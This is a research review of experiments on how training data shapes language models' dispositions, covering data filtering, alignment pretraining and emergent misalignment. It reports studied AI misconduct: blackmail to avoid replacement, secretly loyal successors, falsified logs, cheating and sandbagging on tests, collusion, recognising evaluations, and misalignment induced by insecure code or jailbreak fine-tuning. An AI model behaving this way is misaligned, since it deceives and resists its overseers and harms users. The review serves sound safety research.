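Millière argues that a model often needs harmful knowledge to recognise a dangerous request, which suggests that filtering could make refusals harder to train. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. They tried filtering both single tokens and whole documents. In the strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model neither read it nor learned to predict it. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

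Rathi and Radford then trained chat versions of these models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

They think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whenever a question contained tokens it had never trained on, which is easier than judging whether a question is dangerous. In support of this, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

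A developer can train a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows almost nothing about. This is some evidence that knowledge and disposition are separable, but refusing in response to unfamiliar words is a very simple disposition that doesn't involve wanting to protect patients.

### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added harmful text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models on each mixture. Every mixture had the same amount of clean text, so models trained on more 4chan text also had more text overall, between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens.

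Li and colleagues expected some toxic text to help because of how networks store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They defined the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over all j other than i

Here v(i) is a unit vector in the direction of concept i. An entanglement of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that the concept's direction lies along the same line as another's. If abuse is rare in a model's training data, the model's direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature's entanglement fell towards that of the other features as its share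 of the data grew.

For the real models, the researchers trained probes on individual attention heads (small components that move information between words) to tell toxic from harmless text. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean one. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because the detoxification method acts on the most accurate heads.

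This method, called steering, pushes the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The researchers compared it with a prompt that asked for respectful text and with two kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, for models trained with no 4chan text and models trained with 10 percent 4chan text.

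| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Respectful prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

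Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, so exposure did change how it tended to write. Under every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, though the difference was small after supervised fine-tuning. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up about 10 percent of the training data. With more 4chan text, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. Strong steering, which produced the very low toxicity score of 2.6, reduced the 10 percent model's general ability to predict text more than it reduced the clean model's.

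Preference optimisation is more informative about dispositions than steering because it changes the model itself. Steering corrects the model from outside as it writes, and works better when the toxic direction is easy to find. Li and colleagues also tried 200 adversarial prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. Under strong steering, 38.5 percent succeeded against the 10 percent model and 46 percent against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

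This study is hard to apply to facts about harm, mainly because 4chan posts are mostly abuse rather than accounts of it. A model trained to continue such posts should be expected to write more insults. The scores also measured only how offensive the text was, so they would not detect a model that gave polite advice on poisoning someone. The experiment shows that more exposure to offensive writing can make it easier to train away, but it did not test the model's objectives.

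### Rewriting harmful text with context

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful text instead of simply keeping or deleting it. They scored web documents from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model turn those with moderate scores into educational material. One original was a web page with a photograph of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism.

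The researchers turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something dangerous and another refuses and explains why. They also used the dialogues to write articles that taught the same moral lessons. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and then gave all the models ordinary safety training.

At that point, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems. The models then complied with harmful requests at these rates:

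- 38.8 percent after pretraining on the unfiltered web text
- 43.8 percent after pretraining only on the documents scored 0
- 33.6 percent when the rewritten documents were included
- 25.1 percent when the refusal dialogues were added
- 20.0 percent when the moral lessons were added as well

Training only on the safest text made the model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the safest documents also cover a narrower range of subjects, and a five-point difference could have other causes. The filter removed abuse and dangerous instructions as well as histories of violence, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing facts about harm.

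The later improvements are even weaker evidence about the effect of training on facts. The refusal dialogues demonstrate the conduct the developers wanted, though the researchers varied the speakers' names and roles in most of them. The rewritten documents are closer to plain facts, but they add disapproval and explanation to the originals. A fairer test of facts alone would compare the rewritten lynching page with an equally informative account that expressed no judgement.

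Maini and colleagues also scattered a warning token through harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote a reply, a search procedure repeatedly dropped the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Compliance fell to about 8 percent, but it stayed at about 30 percent when the researchers taught the token only during fine-tuning. The model had learned to recognise harmful text by reading a lot of it, and the search used that ability to steer replies away from such text.

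O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering worked well for biology because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and a model that never reads them cannot easily reconstruct it. They think it worked poorly for toxicity because a model needs no precise knowledge to insult people or go along with a harmful request, so removing documents doesn't take the tendency away. Their tests of Maini's models give this some support, since the filtered versions were not consistently better at resisting fine-tuning attacks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applies similar reasoning to text about AI misbehaviour, suggesting that a model which has read little of it probably won't know what makes misbehaviour harmful.

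If the explanation is right, filtering training text can remove a model's knowledge and leave a disposition in place. However, the evidence for this comes from separate studies with different filters, model sizes and tests. Nobody has yet shown both effects in one model by removing its knowledge of a subject and then measuring the model's willingness to do harm with that subject.

### Knowledge in removable modules

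A newer method could make such an experiment possible. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small block of extra neurons to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject, so that developers can later delete the blocks for virology and leave the rest of the model in place. The output of a layer is

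h(out) = E(core)(h(in)) + Σ m(i) · E(i)(h(in))

where h(in) is the input to the layer, E(core) is the general-purpose block, E(i) is the block for subject i, and m(i) is 1 if that block is switched on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both the core and the virology block. Training always adjusts the virology block but adjusts the shared parts only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised learning ends up in the removable block. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random block so that the core learns to work with or without the extra blocks.

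Roland and colleagues measured how much of a model's ability on a topic remained by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted that kind of text equally well. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0.5 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. In a trial on children's stories, a small model with its block for alien encounters switched on scored 0.99 on that topic. Its block for deadlines was off, and it scored 0.61 on stories about them, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never trained on such stories.

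They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, with about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting the blocks removed the specialised knowledge nearly as well as filtering, and the knowledge stayed hard to recover after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the deleted subject. The method also worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Deletion worsened virology prediction more in larger models, compared with ordinary models of the same size, but they still predicted virology text better than smaller models did.

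These results all measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues list instruction training for GRAM models as an open problem, so nobody can yet compare an assistant's choices with the virology block on and off. If developers solve that problem, they could test the same assistant on the same dilemmas in both states, which would avoid the random differences between separate training runs. The comparison would be imperfect because the shared parts of the network also learn some virology, and instruction training might make the assistant's behavior depend on the block in ways unrelated to virology.

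### The missing direct test

A more direct experiment would fine-tune two copies of a finished chat model, one on true, third-person facts about harm, such as poisoning cases and fraud trials, and the other on facts about a neutral subject, matched for length and style. Researchers would then compare what the copies chose when a harmful act would serve some purpose. Searches of machine-learning preprints found no study with this design, although one may exist on a blog or forum. This is a serious gap, because the pretraining experiments above barely test models' choices and this one would cost far less than pretraining a model.

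*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) has the closest design. It continued pretraining models on tweets classed as junk and compared them with models trained on control tweets. Safety got worse in both groups and did not vary consistently with the amount of junk. Without the control group, the researchers might have blamed the junk for a decline that ordinary further training also produced. But junk tweets are not facts about harm, and the study tested reasoning, memory, safety and personality, not objectives. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the same harmful advice in documents and in demonstrations, but puts it in the prompt instead of training on it.

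The direct test would need a knowledge quiz as well as a choice test, to confirm that the first copy had learned the facts. If Hume's separation of belief and desire applies to these models, that copy should score higher on the quiz but pursue the same ends as the other copy. Some of its choices might still differ because its beliefs had changed, as in the earlier sweetener example. Researchers would therefore need to have both copies estimate the probability of each outcome before attributing a different choice to a different objective.

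Training a third copy on harmful demonstrations would show whether the choice test can detect a change. If that copy also made the same choices as the neutral one, finding no effect from the facts would be very weak evidence that they had none.

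## Experiments that add documents about AI misbehaviour

Researchers have tested text about AI systems more directly than text about harm in the world. They had a specific claim to check, Turner's argument that predictions of AI misbehaviour can help to bring it about. The research group Geodesic trained models on a large collection of machine-written accounts of AI systems behaving well or badly, and found large changes in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. OpenAI then trained a more capable model on part of the same collection, and the changes appeared on those questions but hardly anywhere else.

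### Models that differ in what they read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues compared models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, which included multiple-choice questions so that the models would know the format of the test. The models differed in what they read about AI:

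- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, with whatever it contained about AI.
- The filtered model read similar text with most mentions of AI removed.
- The negative model read the unfiltered text plus documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1 percent of its training.
- The positive model read the unfiltered text plus the same amount of text about AI systems that behave well.

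The keyword filter discarded any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any document that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". This removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text, including a good deal of technical writing and a news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. Because the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as alarming text, comparing the filtered and unfiltered models can't isolate the effect of stories about misbehaviour.

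Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions for the test, each with a good and a bad option. It based 2,671 on blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. In one question based on an article, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values while appearing faithful. The bad option usually offers some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down.

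To make the added documents, the researchers gave a language model an article question, the option that the AI system in the story chose, the option it rejected and a list of themes. The language model then wrote a news report, research paper, lecture, film synopsis or similar text that explained how the system's preferences had led to its choice. The language model had to paraphrase the options. On average, each article question had about 2,800 positive documents and about as many negative ones. The researchers made no documents for the textbook questions.

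### What the documents changed

Tice and colleagues included the added documents throughout training for some models, only in midtraining for others, and only in an extra billion tokens at the very end for a third group. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad option. The last column shows the results after post-training, with no description of the assistant in the prompt.

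| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Negative, throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| Negative, at the end only | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Positive, throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Positive, at the end only | 1 | 1 | 15 |

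Before post-training, positive documents cut bad choices on the article questions from 45 to 9 percent. Negative documents spread through training raised them only to 51 percent, and had no effect on the textbook questions. The positive documents cut the odds of a bad choice on the article questions by a factor of about eight, while the negative ones raised them by a factor of about 1.3. If the model treated each document as evidence about AI assistants, we might expect similar numbers of positive and negative documents to have effects closer in size. Tice and colleagues do not explain the difference.

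A model that couldn't tell the two options apart would score 50 percent, because the researchers presented every pair in both orders. The unfiltered model scored close to that, at 45 percent. It may have made a real mixture of good and bad choices, or it may have been too small to follow many of the scenarios. The negative model's 51 percent is even closer to 50, so it is weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave. The models that read negative documents late provide better evidence, since a model can't reach 67 or 74 percent by guessing. The researchers did one training run per condition, at about $35,000 each, and the published error margins cover only differences in prompt wording.

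Timing made a large difference. Half a billion tokens of documents at the end of training changed the answers more than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout. The model that read negative documents throughout gave fewer bad answers after the first part of midtraining than before it, even though it was still reading them at the same rate. The researchers found no fault in their set-up that would explain this.

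### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimisation on about 270,000 pairs of replies. About 150,000 of the conversations concerned safety. The gap between the unfiltered and positive models shrank from 36 percentage points to 22. When the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad option 34 percent of the time and the positive model 9 percent.

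The positive documents' effect therefore weakened but lasted. Post-training made the positive model slightly worse, raising its score without the description from 9 to 13 percent. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test was about deception and power. Other training can also produce a low score. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size trained without the added documents, scored 15 percent.

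Documents about AI misbehaviour had opposite effects depending on when they were added to training. The model trained on them throughout ended up better than the unfiltered model, at 27 percent compared with 35 percent. The two models trained on them late ended up worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with posts from 4chan. That could explain the 27 percent, but it doesn't explain why late exposure didn't also help.

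An early draft of the study reported that further training on harmless material made some models drift back towards their rates before post-training, which would have meant that post-training had only hidden the earlier tendency. The researchers withdrew this finding after a run with more data. In the current version, they fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them, so there is no good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning shifts them in either direction.

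The researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered, filtered, negative and positive models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All of them developed emergent misalignment, and none of the pretraining conditions gave consistent protection. A modest number of harmful demonstrations was enough to produce broadly harmful replies, even in the positive models. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a positive model trained on the financial advice recommended absolute censorship.

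### How close the test was to the training text

The article questions are a poor test of general conduct because the researchers built the documents from them. A positive model was trained on thousands of accounts of what an AI system chose, and why, when it faced much the same dilemma as the one in the question. It could answer well by recalling what AI systems do in that situation, without having a general tendency to be honest or to accept human control.

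The textbook questions are a fairer test, and training on the positive documents worked almost as well on them. But these questions are still close to the documents. Claude wrote both sets in the same two-option format, and both repeatedly cover deception, shutdown and human oversight. A model would do well on both if it had learned to pick the cautious, transparent option whenever a question describes an AI system in a high-stakes situation.

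Tice and colleagues also tried positive documents that were less like the test. They rewrote public-domain novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, to include a kindly AI companion, and wrote stories about a virtuous character represented by a newly invented token. Both reduced bad choices much less than the documents based on the questions, even though the rewritten novels contained more text than the batches of those documents added late in training. The researchers concede that similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. Much of a novel also describes scenery and other characters, so a given amount of text contains less about how an AI system should behave.

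Personality questions are another check because they cover traits rather than AI safety. The added documents made little difference to the five standard traits, such as agreeableness. Before post-training, positive documents lowered scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of the differences. The filtered model gave more answers typical of these dark traits than the unfiltered model, even though it chose fewer bad options on the main test. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned too little about AI systems to answer consistently, so its answers fell closer to chance. A lower score on the main test therefore doesn't reliably indicate better character overall.

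The researchers also gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It chose the bad option less than 1 percent of the time when the prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99 percent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The good and bad options are thus easy to tell apart, and a capable model's score depends almost entirely on the character specified in the prompt. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. The fall from 45 to 9 percent is strong evidence that the documents changed this prediction.

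### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026 by Tomek Korbak, Cameron Raymond and colleagues, applied the same idea to a more realistic training process. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of negative ones. They left a third copy out of this stage.

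All three copies then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The models did about equally well on tests of science and programming, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behaviour. In every test of behaviour, the researchers prompted the models to reason before they answered or acted.

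On the Geodesic questions, as expected, the positive model did best, the negative model did worst, and the copy trained on neither kind of document fell in between. The gaps were smaller than in the Geodesic study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models also chose the good option far more often than the Geodesic models had.

The chat tests were less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven of them, including these:

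- Real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which earlier models had tended to deceive the user
- Difficult decisions in fields such as health, engineering and law, scored for concern about people's long-term welfare
- A scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced
- Opportunities to remove safety checks in order to make a system more efficient

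The positive and negative models scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The positive model did better in the blackmail scenario, and the negative model did better on the difficult decisions. Both scored at least as well as the copy without documents on every chat test, and the improvement over that copy was substantial on the two tests where the models differed.

The agentic tests gave the models tasks to carry out, some of which offered chances to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others were programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly, so any model that passed the automatic checks must have cheated. The positive model did best on tests of colluding with another AI agent and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

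### Why the results differ

The table lists the main differences between the studies. Their results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because in both studies the documents had their clearest effects on the same questions.

| | Models of 6.9 billion parameters | Model similar to o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or about 500 million late in training | 340 million tokens after pretraining |
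| Later training | Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, with safety examples | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Questions close to the documents | Large effect of positive documents | Expected order, with smaller gaps |
| Other tests | Little lasting effect on personality, and no protection from emergent misalignment | No consistent difference between positive and negative documents |

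The best-supported explanation is that the documents have more effect on tests that resemble them. OpenAI ran all its tests on the same three models, so differences in size or post-training can't by themselves explain why the documents mattered on one kind of test and not on another. The Geodesic results follow a similar pattern, with large effects on questions close to the documents and small ones on personality. However, OpenAI's chat and agentic tests differ from the multiple-choice questions in format as well as subject. Asking OpenAI's models the Geodesic questions without the lettered options would help separate the effects of format and subject.

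Researchers from both teams later ran a related experiment, reported in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that behave unsafely only in a special "quarantine" mode, then fine-tuned it to give risky advice, with a prompt saying that it was in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. On six broader tests, including an open-ended version of the Geodesic questions, the rate of bad behaviour was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for the comparison model.

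Documents about AI systems going rogue also limited the spread of risky advice, although they described a different kind of misconduct. So documents can affect behaviour on tests that don't closely resemble them. However, the bad behaviour came from the later fine-tuning, and the documents affected only how far it spread. Many of the documents also contained sample conversations as well as description. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, worked at least as well.

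Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference between the studies, since the Geodesic models had none. OpenAI's models improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, whichever documents they were trained on, and this improvement was larger than the effect of the documents. The ship-crew experiment by Baines and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Documents about the rulebook raised rule-following by 34 percentage points over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

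Reinforcement learning does not always erase the effect of documents. The quarantine documents still reduced misalignment when O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic has reported lasting effects from its constitutional documents. OpenAI's models still differed on the multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably weakens the effect of documents, by an amount that depends on what it rewards.

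The evidence on model size is mixed. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on their smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters, at any dose they tried, but had clear effects on models of up to about 110 billion. The quarantine method worked at 120 billion parameters, but not reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion. Neither pattern suggests that larger models become immune to such documents. However, more capable models may have less room to improve. OpenAI's models already chose the good option on most of the questions, which limits how much the positive documents could add.

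OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient, so that the model more readily detects when a situation raises questions of honesty or safety. Each document describes a good option and a bad one and explains the choice between them, so even a negative document contains information about good conduct. Salience could explain why both of OpenAI's document-trained models beat the third copy on some chat tests. It is also consistent with Geodesic's finding that a model trained on negative documents throughout did better than the unfiltered model after post-training.

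The Geodesic models trained on negative documents late are harder to reconcile with this idea, because their timing was closest to OpenAI's and they remained worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. OpenAI's comparison also lacks a control. Its third copy received no extra training, so some of the improvement could have come from further training on any text. Training a copy on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject would show how much.

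The documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests. Many of them describe AI systems under evaluation, and a model that has read them might behave well because it suspects that researchers are watching. OpenAI raises this possibility but did not test it. The largest gains over the third copy came on artificial scenarios rather than real ChatGPT conversations, as we would expect if the models were recognising tests. But other artificial tests showed no such gain, so this is weak evidence. Researchers could check whether the models mention being tested in their written reasoning, or compare how they behave in scenarios that look like tests and in ones that look like ordinary use.

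### Outputs, dispositions and objectives

The Geodesic study measured outputs: which of two answer letters a model preferred. The preference held across thousands of questions and several prompt formats, so it also shows a disposition, but only in how the model answers questions about AI systems in described dilemmas. The models were too small for realistic tasks with tools, so the study doesn't show whether a model that chose to report a security flaw when answering a question would also report one during a real task.

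OpenAI's chat and agentic tests cover a wider range of dispositions, and the agentic tests record what a model does as well as what it says. Negative documents did not make its model consistently more deceptive in conversation or more inclined to cheat. This counts against a broad change in the model's character, at least after training on 340 million tokens followed by this kind of reasoning training. The evidence is limited because each condition was run only once and an average can hide opposite effects on different tests.

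Neither study measured objectives. A model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement might be protecting itself, or it might be continuing a familiar kind of story about AI. To tell which, researchers would have to make blackmail impossible and see whether the model tried another way to avoid replacement, even when that interfered with its assigned task. The bad options in the Geodesic questions would serve many possible objectives, but the model gives up nothing by choosing them, so its choices are weak evidence that it has any of those objectives.

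Turner's argument depends on the model expecting AI systems to misbehave, and neither team measured that expectation separately from the model's own choices. If OpenAI's negative model never formed the expectation, then it didn't learn what the documents described. If it did form the expectation and behaved well anyway, then its belief didn't determine its conduct, which Hume's view allows. Researchers could test which happened by asking the same model what another company's AI system would probably do in each situation and comparing those predictions with its own behaviour.

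## The same content as description, demonstration, truth or falsehood

The documents about AI misbehaviour differed from those about good behaviour in tone, plot and outcome at once. Other researchers have kept the content almost the same and changed one thing, such as who seems to be speaking, what the speaker is trying to do, or whether the statement is true. They have done this with insecure code, reckless advice and wrong answers to everyday questions.

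### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each one, a user asked for something simple, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replied with code that an attacker could exploit, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers also removed comments from the code and searched it for telltale words, as they explain in their replies to referees in the *Peer Review File*.

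Quanta Magazine reports that the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a small set of selected questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers fixed the larger set in advance and used it to check that the result did not depend on the original eight questions. The lower figure probably better reflects how far the behaviour had spread.

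The most informative part of the study is a control model trained on the same code, but with the users' messages rewritten so that each user asked for insecure code and gave a harmless reason, such as a computer security class. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study, Evans (2025) says that this model showed "basically no misalignment". A model trained on secure code showed none either.

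The insecure and educational versions had the same topic, code and speaker, but the assistant treated the user differently. In the insecure version, it gave a user who knew little about security a program that an attacker could break into. In the educational version, it gave the user the insecure code they had asked for.

One of the referees took this as evidence that fine-tuning in effect strengthens whatever motive would explain a reply. Evans gives a similar explanation, along the lines of the earlier persona calculation. He adds that an assistant that was malicious only about code would also fit the examples. But every example shows bad behavior, so nothing in the training keeps the assistant well behaved elsewhere.

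Another referee doubted that the control shows so much. They suggested that the educational prompts might be strong, harmless cues that override what the model has learned, without the model having drawn any conclusion about motives. Betley and colleagues replied by citing later work. In that work, subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice, and researchers found internal features for toxic characters and sarcastic advice. Neither finding tests the educational prompts, so the objection remains largely unanswered.

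Later research by Dubiński and colleagues gives the objection some support. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that inoculation prompting can hide emergent misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training data. The educational control works in much the same way, so its near-zero rate on ordinary questions shows that the user's request limited where the bad behaviour appeared. The model might still misbehave in a conversation about a security class.

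A further control helps clarify what "purpose" means. The researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, such as for help building a bomb. This jailbroken model gave malicious answers to harmless questions much less often than the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests. Training a model to quietly harm users who want ordinary help thus seems to carry over to unrelated questions more than training it to openly help with harm that users request, although the jailbreaking data also differed from the code in subject and style.

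The controls can't separate harming the user from hiding the harm, because the insecure-code assistant does both. Researchers could train a model on exchanges in which the assistant volunteers insecure code and then warns the user about it. If that model didn't become misaligned, hiding the harm would be more important than causing it.

None of this requires the model to have an objective. Betley and colleagues take the view that the behaviour is not goal-directed, and in the *Peer Review File* they support it with a test in which it made no important difference whether the prompt said the model would gain or lose points. One referee noticed that some answers presented harming people as a way to stay safe and others as a pleasure in itself, but the researchers thought it very hard to say anything meaningful about the models' motives.

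### Later models and other kinds of bad advice

The rate of misalignment varies widely between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model than GPT-4o, gave fewer misaligned answers, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless researchers asked it for code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment in the original study was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3 percent or less on the larger set of questions.

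GPT-4.1, a later model, was much more susceptible. The table gives the percentages of misaligned answers that James Chua and colleagues obtained after training on insecure code or subtly harmful advice, as the *Peer Review File* reports them.

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18 | 48 |
| Legal advice | 5 | 40 |
| Security advice | 14 | 51 |
| Insecure code | not reported | 48 |

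In most of the model families researchers have compared, except Gemma, larger models gave more misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 was the newest OpenAI model open to outside fine-tuning when Betley and colleagues wrote their replies, so these figures are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Safety training does not seem to be the cause, because models with only pretraining also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, as did a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Researchers had to format their questions to the pretrained models as coding tasks, since those models otherwise replied to everything with code. Some answers still had nothing to do with programming. One model, asked to fill in a web page for a bored visitor, suggested self-harm.

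A small number of bad examples in a large training set may do no visible damage. In tests by OpenAI researchers, at least 75 percent of the training code had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, compared with 25 percent for bad medical advice. Further training on a modest number of good examples, even on an unrelated subject, removed most of the misalignment. Because the change is so easy to reverse, it looks more like a shift between ways of responding that the model already had than a new, firmly held aim.

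In another of the original experiments, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists without the instruction. The lists had no harmful content in the ordinary sense, but they contained many numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers when the question came in a similar format. Lists written under a harmless instruction, or under none, had no such effect.

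### Reckless advice as demonstration or document

The insecure-code study varied the purpose of a reply but kept the assistant as its author. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Peiyang Liu and colleagues varied how the same advice was presented to a model. They put eight existing answers recommending risky investments or dangerous sports in a prompt. In one version, the answers appeared as an assistant's replies to users, with a space left for the next reply. In the other, they appeared as extracts from documents, without the users' questions. The prompt then asked the model something else.

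They repeated the experiment with ten sets of eight answers for each subject, using the same 64 questions every time. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, counting one as misaligned only if it was also coherent. With demonstrations in the prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6 percent of the time for finance and 32.3 percent for sports. With documents, the rates were 0.6 and 0.8 percent. The gaps, calculated before rounding, were 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points, and demonstrations produced the higher rate in all ten sets.

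Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical danger, so a model could have scored badly just by staying on the subject. The researchers removed these questions and those about health, crime and people in crisis, which left 35, and the gaps barely changed. Two people also labelled a sample of 320 answers without knowing which version had produced each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found almost the same difference.

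Demonstrations and documents differ in layout as well as in meaning. To find out which feature mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice in several other ways:

| How the advice appeared | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Assistant demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
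| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0 |

A question-and-answer layout had no effect by itself. Even attributing the advice to an assistant had very little effect unless the prompt told the model to continue in the same style. When it did, documents produced more misalignment than demonstrations had. The instruction did not cause misalignment without the bad advice. Models told to continue the style of safe documents gave no misaligned answers, even when those documents were matched to the harmful ones in length.

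A description can also replace examples. When the prompt contained no advice and only described a misaligned character for the model to adopt, 68.8 percent of answers in the finance version were misaligned. So whether a text specifies how the model should behave matters more than whether it is a description or a demonstration. A description of the role the model is supposed to play specifies this, unlike a document about reckless investors.

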